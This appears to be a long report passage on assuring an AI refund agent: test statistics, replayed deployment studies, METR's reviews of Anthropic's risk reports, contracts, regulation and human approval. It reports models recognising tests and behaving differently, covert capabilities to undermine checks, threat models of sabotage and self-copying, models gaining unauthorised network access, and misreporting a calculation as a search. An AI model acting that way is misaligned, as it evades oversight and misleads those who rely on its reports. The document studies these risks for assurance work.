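The retailer can also invalidate the calculation by testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose it tries ten versions of its instructions, all with a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each has a 5% chance of passing a thousand cases without a failure, so there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Reusing the same cases makes this worse, because staff gradually adjust the instructions to fit them. The retailer should set aside fresh cases and use them once, on the version it means to release.

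### Why tests cannot establish very low failure rates

Designers of safety-critical computer systems faced the same statistical problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their interest in it began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years, and even a thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years.

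Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that the dependability demanded of the most critical software is often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that it usually hasn't been rigorously demonstrated. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

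A firm could try to avoid lengthy testing by calculating a failure rate from how its software is built. Suppose it uses two separate systems and acts only when both agree. If each fails once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, they should make the same mistake only once in a million. But the graders that repeated each other's errors show how far language models can be from independence. Checking the one-in-a-million rate directly would take three million trials without a joint failure.

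Limiting the damage an agent can do is a better solution, because it lowers the standard that the test has to meet. With its $10,000 cap, the smaller retailer would need about 12,000 disaster-free refunds, or five weeks' worth, to show by the 3/n rule that the agent at least breaks even. Without the cap, it would need 6 million, which would take 50 years.

### How the calculation breaks down

The 3/n rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the work the agent will do. A sample taken only in spring would miss Christmas returns. The test environment may also differ from the live one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measured how much this matters. The researchers took past conversations with the company's ChatGPT, removed the old model's last response and had a new model write its own. They counted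 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new responses, then compared these forecasts with what happened after release. Across several releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was far less accurate. Williams and colleagues predicted from the replays that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live software, and fewer to changes in what users asked. The retailer could make a similar mistake if its test copy of the payment tool always responded instantly, because its tests wouldn't show what the agent does when the real tool stalls.

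Trials can also be less independent than they look. If the retailer runs 100 cases ten times each, it has 1,000 trials but only 100 different requests. If the agent's success depends mostly on the kind of request, the ten runs add little, and the upper limit is closer to 3% than to 0.3%. Repeated runs measure the agent's consistency, but the retailer needs more cases to learn how well the agent handles the variety of its work.

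A test result also applies only to the version tested. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, 11 became at least 1.5 times more or less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The retailer can ask for a fixed version of the model if the developer allows it. It should also keep a set of cases that the agent normally passes and rerun them whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes. Rerunning them will quickly show a large deterioration, but a few hundred cases are too few to detect a rise from 1 failure in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

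### Models that recognise a test

A more awkward problem is that a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The experiment shows that models can often make this distinction when asked, but not how often they make it unprompted or whether it changes their behaviour.

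Evidence on that last point is mixed. Hua and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests, which proves only that such a model can exist. Other experiments have used ordinary models. In one by Schoen and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. A similar intervention by Knecht and colleagues (2026), on models with publicly available weights, had at most small effects on their answers. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, suppressing internal signals linked to noticing tests and monitoring made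 the model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception.

Anthropic took the problem seriously enough to withhold the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the company said the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so it did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation.

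Most of this research concerns harmful requests and extreme scenarios, and none of it shows that agents handle refunds more carefully in a test than in real use. If they did, running more trials would not help, because the same bias would affect every trial. The retailer would calculate a more precise limit for a failure rate that applied only to tests.

Using real material reduces the risk. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% for traditional tests that mainly use artificial examples. The retailer can likewise replay past customer requests, keeping the typos and irrelevant complaints and avoiding placeholder names such as "Test User 1". Replays cannot show how a customer would have reacted to a different answer, and OpenAI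 does not expect them to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Trial runs and gradual release

The remaining differences between the test and the real work disappear only when the agent does that work. The retailer can start with a trial run in which each new request goes to both a clerk and the agent. The clerk's decision takes effect, and the software records what the agent would have done. The clerk should decide without seeing the agent's answer, which may sway the decision. A senior clerk then reviews the disagreements, along with a random sample of the agreements to find cases where both were wrong.

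Two weeks of this trial would cover 28,000 current requests. Clerks are already answering them, so the extra labour is mostly in the reviews. The trial also measures the clerks' own error rate. If clerks wrongly pay 2% of claims, an agent that wrongly pays 1% may be an improvement even though it would fail the one-in-a-thousand contract. But the agent's decisions never reach customers during the trial, so it doesn't test how customers would dispute them or how fraudsters would adapt.

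To see those reactions, the retailer has to let some decisions take effect. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) says that shoppers and merchants have so far mainly used agents to make recommendations, with people completing the transactions. The next step is to let the agent complete a small share of them. Some firms have taken a similar step in software. In Plumb's survey, 32% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said they allow unreviewed changes to live systems for specific low-risk agents or changes.

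The retailer could give the agent a random 1% of the claims under $50. The choice should be random because staff would tend to pick easy cases. The clerks would handle the rest, which gives the retailer a comparison group under the same conditions. If a bad batch of kettles causes a rush of complaints, for example, both groups face it.

A small release is safe, but it produces evidence slowly. If 1% comes to 20 claims a day, the agent can wrongly pay out at most $1,000 a day, but the retailer needs 150 days to collect the 3,000 clean cases its contract requires. At 200 claims a day, it needs 15 days and risks up to $10,000 a day. If the agent agreed with the clerks on thousands of current requests during the trial run, the retailer can reasonably start with the larger share.

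The retailer also has to wait before it counts a case as error-free. It may discover wrong payments only at the weekly reconciliation, and complaints about wrong refusals may take weeks to arrive. If it expands the release every Monday because the previous week brought no complaints, it may reach full volume before it learns of the first week's failures.

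## What developers, outside auditors and regulators add to the firm's own tests

The retailer's own tests show how its agent handles refunds, but little about how the developer trained the model, what the model has done in other organisations' systems, or when the developer will replace it. The developer knows far more about these things than any customer and publishes some of what it knows. Outside reviewers occasionally see more, and a few governments now require developers to report serious incidents.

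### What the developer publishes

A system card is a document that a developer releases with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the weaknesses it found. Deployers can best use it as a source of test cases. If a card mentions that the model sometimes reports finishing work it never did, the retailer can check whether its agent promises refunds without issuing them. The retailer should also check the card for which version the developer tested, and with what surrounding software and safeguards. In OpenAI's replay study, differences in software explained most of the largest forecasting errors.

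Developers' safety scores are hard for deployers to use. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Caroline Ryan, describes a post in which Anthropic conceded that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. Results can change with the order of the answer options. A model that refuses every question about self-harm could do well on a test that counts refusals while failing to help a person in crisis. A deployer usually can't rerun the tests to check for such problems, because the developer may have run them with the normal safeguards switched off and has good reason to keep some questions secret.

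Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report does not cover wrong refunds, but its misalignment argument still matters to the retailer because that argument and the retailer's own tests depend on the same assumption.

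*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's account on the forum LessWrong, breaks down Anthropic's argument about misalignment risk. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself to outside computers. It then considers how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would prevent that harm. Anthropic has already seen some misalignment in its models but expects little catastrophic harm from the kinds it knows about. It is less confident that its safeguards would contain an unknown flaw affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, so it argues mainly that such a flaw is very unlikely to exist.

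Most of these steps rely on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on their behaviour. If the claim is right, finding no serious misconduct is evidence that there is little to find, but otherwise the models may have hidden it. The retailer's own clean test results could mislead in the same way if the model can recognise a test. The retailer cannot check the claim itself, and Anthropic lists the possibility that it is wrong among the limitations of its report.

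### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. In October, three of its staff assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The argument covered Mythos 5 and an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic's previous report had rated the risk "very low" (ai.rud.is, 2026, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*).

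Jurkovic and colleagues thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

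Agreement on these grounds offers a deployer little reassurance, because a model that could not subvert a government might still be able to drain a refund account. Limited ability is also a temporary safeguard. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR later estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The October review covered the models as they stood in July, and Anthropic had released a newer one, Opus 5, in the meantime.

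METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence Anthropic described supported its conclusion, but they could not inspect the records behind that evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR had once before accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests,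 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release. In its March review of the same model, METR (2026) also counted several weeks of public use without a major incident in the model's favour. This kind of evidence doesn't exist when a model is released, and it comes from the earliest customers using the model.

METR had much better access for two reports in November than it had in October. Anthropic supplied it with internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed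 that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take more of METR's view on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster too.

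### Certificates, product tests and audits

Suppliers often answer questions about trust with a certificate. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, an organisation needs a policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, records and a way of correcting problems. An outside certification body checks that it has these and uses them. The standard sets no maximum failure rate, so a supplier could hold the certificate and sell an agent that gets one refund in ten wrong, provided it had assessed that risk and followed its own procedures.

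A product test comes closer to measuring what the retailer wants to know, but it covers only one version of a system on one set of tasks. An independent audit compares a stated claim with the evidence for it. Its value depends on how precise the claim is, what the auditor could see and who could block publication. METR's October review was an audit in this loose sense, although METR had far less access than a financial auditor would expect.

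| | What the assessor examines | What a good result supports | What the retailer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, responsibilities and records | The supplier has an orderly way of managing AI | How often any system fails |
| Product test | One version on a set of tasks | A limit on the failure rate for those tasks | How the system does on other tasks, or after an update |
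| Independent audit | The evidence for a stated claim | That claim, at the date of the audit | Anything outside the claim, or that the auditor could not see |

For the refund agent, a product test on the retailer's own past requests is more useful than either of the others. The certificate helps show whether the supplier is organised enough to notice a fault and tell its customers. The retailer should still check the certificate's stated scope, because it can cover one department or product and leave out the one for sale.

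### What the contract can secure

The retailer needs enough notice of a model change to test the new version before the developer withdraws the old one. A two-week trial run, a 15-day partial release and a few weeks' wait for complaints take about two months in total, so with only 30 days' notice the retailer would have to use an agent it had not finished testing or go without one. The contract should count changes to the developer's safety filters as model changes, since they can alter the agent's answers even when the model's name stays the same.

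The retailer can keep some of the logs itself, because requests, replies and tool calls all pass through its software. But only the developer knows which version produced each reply and whether a filter blocked or changed it. The contract should entitle the retailer to those details and set how long the developer keeps them, because a customer may dispute a refund months later.

A duty to report incidents helps only once the developer has noticed one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the incidents in July. It found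 the fourth, from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report also revealed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in a classifier that screens for dangerous material. A customer whose contract required incident reports within 72 hours would not have learned of either problem while it was happening.

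A large bank may be able to negotiate a right to audit its supplier, but a small retailer almost certainly can't and would not have the staff to carry out an audit. It can ask for outside reviewers' full reports instead, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. It should also ask who chose the reviewers, what they could see and whether the developer could block publication.

### Duties that apply to deployers

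From 2011, detailed official guidance known as SR 11-7 described how American banks should validate and monitor their models, meaning mainly statistical tools such as credit scores. On 17 April 2026 three federal regulators replaced it with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which one of the three announced the change, excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore still covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not a language-model agent that deals with the same applicants.

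The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, and the regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Orrick advises banks to rely on their general risk management for AI agents. The regulators have said they will ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, which may lead to new expectations.

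Some of the guidance would suit agents anyway. It calls for "effective challenge", which means review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. It also covers suppliers that withhold information, and says the principles of model risk management still apply even where a bank can't validate a supplier's model. In practice, such a bank has to learn more from the model's results. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, predicts that examiners will ask about agents regardless of what the guidance omits. It suggests that a bank should be able to name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

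The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has addressed AI more directly. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, proposes 12 practices. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) summarises them as covering governance across the organisation, the life of each system from selection to human oversight, and cyber risk. The board's decisions are not binding, and the report creates no new international standard. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden nevertheless expects national supervisors to draw on the report, and advises financial firms to keep a central inventory of their AI and strengthen their management of suppliers. The board planned to publish a final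 version in October 2026. Firms that trade face older and much more specific rules on automated orders.

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on deployers, mostly for high-risk uses such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A refund agent is probably not a high-risk use. Since August, however, providers of systems that talk to people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A retailer that builds an agent on a rented model and runs it under its own name may count as the provider.

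American state laws on the most advanced models mostly regulate developers. California already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027. These reports go to state authorities, so a deployer still needs a contract clause requiring the developer to notify it as well. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Until those audits begin, a deployer depends on reviews that developers agree to voluntarily.

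### Who pays when the system is wrong

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held a deployer liable for its chatbot's wrong information. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

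This was a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a statement that a system generated. But a firm is unlikely to find it easier to disown a payment made by its own software than a statement. The retailer should assume that it will have to honour its agent's promises and take responsibility for its actions.

The retailer may not be able to recover much of its agent's losses from the developer. American Banker reports that suppliers' contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the retailer pays its developer $3,000 a month, it could recover at most $36,000, but the agent can lose $100,000 in a day without breaching its daily cap. The retailer has to be able to absorb the rest.

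Insurance may not fill the gap either. Since 1 January 2026, insurers in the United States can use standard wording that excludes generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which cover a business's liability for injuries, property damage and harms such as libel. The wording is optional, so the retailer has to check whether its own policy includes it. These policies don't cover wrong refunds anyway, because those are the retailer's own loss. The exclusion would matter if the agent told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes made the customer ill. American Banker cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, although hardly anyone was using it in 2021.

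### Whether outside assurance creates false comfort

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He says METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. Presenting such an arrangement as a real check could be worse than having no check, if it persuades people that somebody is in control.

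METR lives on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The terms have improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access like that of employees. The Japanese journalist Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. That removes one of the weaknesses of the October review, but the objection about authority remains because Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally and no law requires it to continue.

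Outside evaluations have exposed problems that customers could not have discovered. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise in which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI. The two found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal safeguards. The January hacking incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing material for METR. These cases are strong evidence that deployers who rely on their own tests miss important problems.

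The outside review of OpenAI's safeguards is limited evidence that deployers can rely on them. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a summary. Customers cannot tell from the summary how serious the flaws were or whether they are gone.

American Banker warns that AI committees and lists of approved tools can make it look as if a firm has dealt with a risk when nobody has. A supplier's certificate would do the same if the firm filed it instead of running a test. A deployer can guard against this by acting on bad news more readily than on good. If reviewers report that a developer's monitoring is weak, the retailer can lower its daily cap that week and add new cases to its hostile test set. A favourable review of catastrophic risk gives the retailer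 no reason to raise the cap, because the reviewers have never looked at its refunds.

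## Human approval of the system's actions

None of those outside reviewers looks at refunds, so the retailer may want its own clerks to check the agent's decisions. Many firms rely on such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The checks help only if reviewers notice the mistakes, and in several experiments people missed most of the mistakes yet felt sure of their work.

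### Four forms of review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, agreed on plans with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Many agent products also prompt the user to approve each action.

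| Form of review | What the reviewer must know | Time it takes the retailer | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The claim, the order record and the policy | Nearly 17 hours a day at 30 seconds per refund | Mistakes that look like ordinary refunds |
| Approving a plan | The aim, and what each step would affect | Perhaps ten minutes per batch | Departures from the plan and problems that arise later |
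| Watching, with the power to interrupt | What normal work looks like and how to stop it | Someone on duty whenever the agent runs | Anything that finishes before the watcher reacts |
| Reviewing a sample afterwards | Enough to decide the case afresh | 3 hours 20 minutes a day for 100 cases | Most individual mistakes |

A clerk who approves each action needs to see more than the action itself. If the screen shows only "refund $40", the clerk can check only whether the amount looks normal. If somebody had been asked to approve the PocketOS deletion, they would have had the same problem, because little in the command showed that it would affect the live database.

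Approving a plan works well when the agent will take a batch of similar actions. If it proposes to refund everyone who bought a recalled kettle, a manager can check whether the list includes customers who have already been refunded. But a sensible plan can make bad execution harder to notice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who accepted an agent's wrong answer often justified their decision by saying the agent's process was "reasonable". The study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work, and people found the fewest errors when they were given a flowchart of the process.

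Watching an agent works when it is slow or its actions are easy to undo. The refund agent would handle a request every 18 seconds over a ten-hour day, and nobody could follow the orders on a trading desk one by one. Crane saw the PocketOS deletion happen, but it took nine seconds and he had no way to reverse it.

Reviewing a sample of payments afterwards can't stop a bad one, but it can reveal a pattern. If a new trick produces 20 bad refunds a day, a daily random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one on the first day and a 95% chance over three days. A single disastrous payment has only a 5% chance of being sampled.

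### What the reviewer's time buys

Checking 2,000 refunds at 30 seconds each takes nearly 17 hours, which is more than two clerks can work in a day. Deciding the same claims without the agent, at two minutes each, would take 67 hours. The retailer therefore saves 50 hours a day, but only if a clerk can properly check a claim in 30 seconds. If a proper check also takes two minutes, the retailer saves no time, and a clerk who still finishes in 30 seconds is skipping part of the check.

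If the agent's failure rate is p and the reviewer catches a share r of the bad actions, then:

remaining failure rate = p × (1 − r)

A clerk who catches half the mistakes cuts a 1% failure rate to 0.5%. To meet the retailer's contractual limit of one wrong payment per thousand, the clerk has to catch 90% of them. The clerk will also reject some good claims, affecting about 40 customers a day if the false alarm rate is 2%.

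The formula uses one detection rate for every kind of mistake, so it overstates how often the clerk will catch a mistake when the clerk and the agent have the same evidence. If the agent paid a claim because a forged receipt looked genuine, the clerk sees the same receipt and will probably miss the forgery too.

At a 1% failure rate, a clerk who catches 70% of the bad refunds stops 14 a day. If each refund is $40, that saves $560 a day, or about $34 for each hour of checking. If the agent's failure rate falls to 0.1%, the same checking saves about $3.40 an hour, so full review of small refunds soon costs more than it recovers.

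Reviewing only some cases is cheaper, but a firm can't tell from an agent's accuracy how many it needs to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. Presumably the second system's doubtful cases were easier to pick out.

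### Why reviewers miss errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the cases contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute this mainly to a change in the decision threshold, with people who expect to find nothing demanding more evidence before they report something. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when they are rare.

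Adding reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes missed even more, because when each person is more likely than not to be wrong, a majority is even more likely to be wrong. Instead of taking a vote, a retailer could let either of two clerks block a refund, which would catch more bad claims but also raise more false alarms.

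These experiments used images, whereas refund claims are mostly text. In several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right, and refund clerks seldom find out. The figures can't be applied directly to refund claims, but they are a reason to measure r at the failure rate the clerks actually face.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced,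 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product they use every day.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. A refund screen that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written reason for every rejection would create the same incentive to let errors through.

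People can put effort into reviewing an agent's work and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks provided. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

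Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They did some checking beyond the compulsory step in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% reflects the defects as much as the people.

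Better displays have so far helped less than hoped. In the last of three studies with 12 people each, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Human review can work well where errors are common. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, catching about 88% of them. It also reports that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to think of something that isn't there.

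### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of how people supervise agents in real work. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for new users.

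Anthropic explains the figures by saying that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch, stepping in when something goes wrong. Other explanations also fit, and Anthropic raises some of them itself. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

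People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases it was slow, stuck or doing too much, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that somebody caught a dangerous action. Claude classified these reasons itself. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions the watchers missed, so it can't show that watching is safer than approving each action. Anthropic nevertheless argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit if regulators followed this advice.

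Two other Anthropic figures often appear alongside these, but they measure how often users accept manual permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Both count individual requests that users saw and exclude actions that ran without a prompt. Many actions do run without one, since by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands. The rise from 93% to 97% could therefore reflect a change in which requests still reach users, rather than in how carefully users read them.

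Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* concludes from the 93% that human approval is "a formality". That may be right, but the figure doesn't prove it. Suppose 20 of the retailer's 2,000 daily refunds are bad. A perfect clerk would approve 99% of the 2,000. Two other clerks could each approve 97%, rejecting 60, and still differ widely in how many bad refunds they catch. If one rejects 18 bad refunds and 42 good ones, while the other rejects 2 bad and 58 good, the first catches 90% of the bad refunds and the second catches 10%.

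Anthropic accepts that most of its prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still thinks such a high approval rate suggests that users click by reflex. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows they will say no when asked about something they care about. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer a different approach rather than because they have noticed a danger.

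A rise in approvals is hard to interpret, because reviewers may be checking less carefully or the system may be doing better work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of code written by people in the same projects declined, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust. But they did not measure the code's quality, and they concede that if the agents improved, approving more would be rational. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

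### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

To tell whether people are reviewing actions carefully or approving them out of habit, a firm needs test cases whose right answer it already knows. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

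This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%, because here every approval was a mistake. It probably overstates the problem for people protecting their own systems, since the testers worked in a test environment and had no project to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But even a detection rate several times higher would be poor.

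The table applies detection rates from four of these studies to the 20 bad refunds a day. None of the studies involved checking refunds, so the table shows only how widely the value of review can vary.

| What people were checking | Errors caught | Bad refunds that would still go out each day |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from speech-recognition software | 88% | 2 or 3 |
| Images in which 1% contained a target | 70% | 6 |
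| Code with a silent defect | 39% | 12 |
| Routine prompts with one dangerous command | 14% | 17 |

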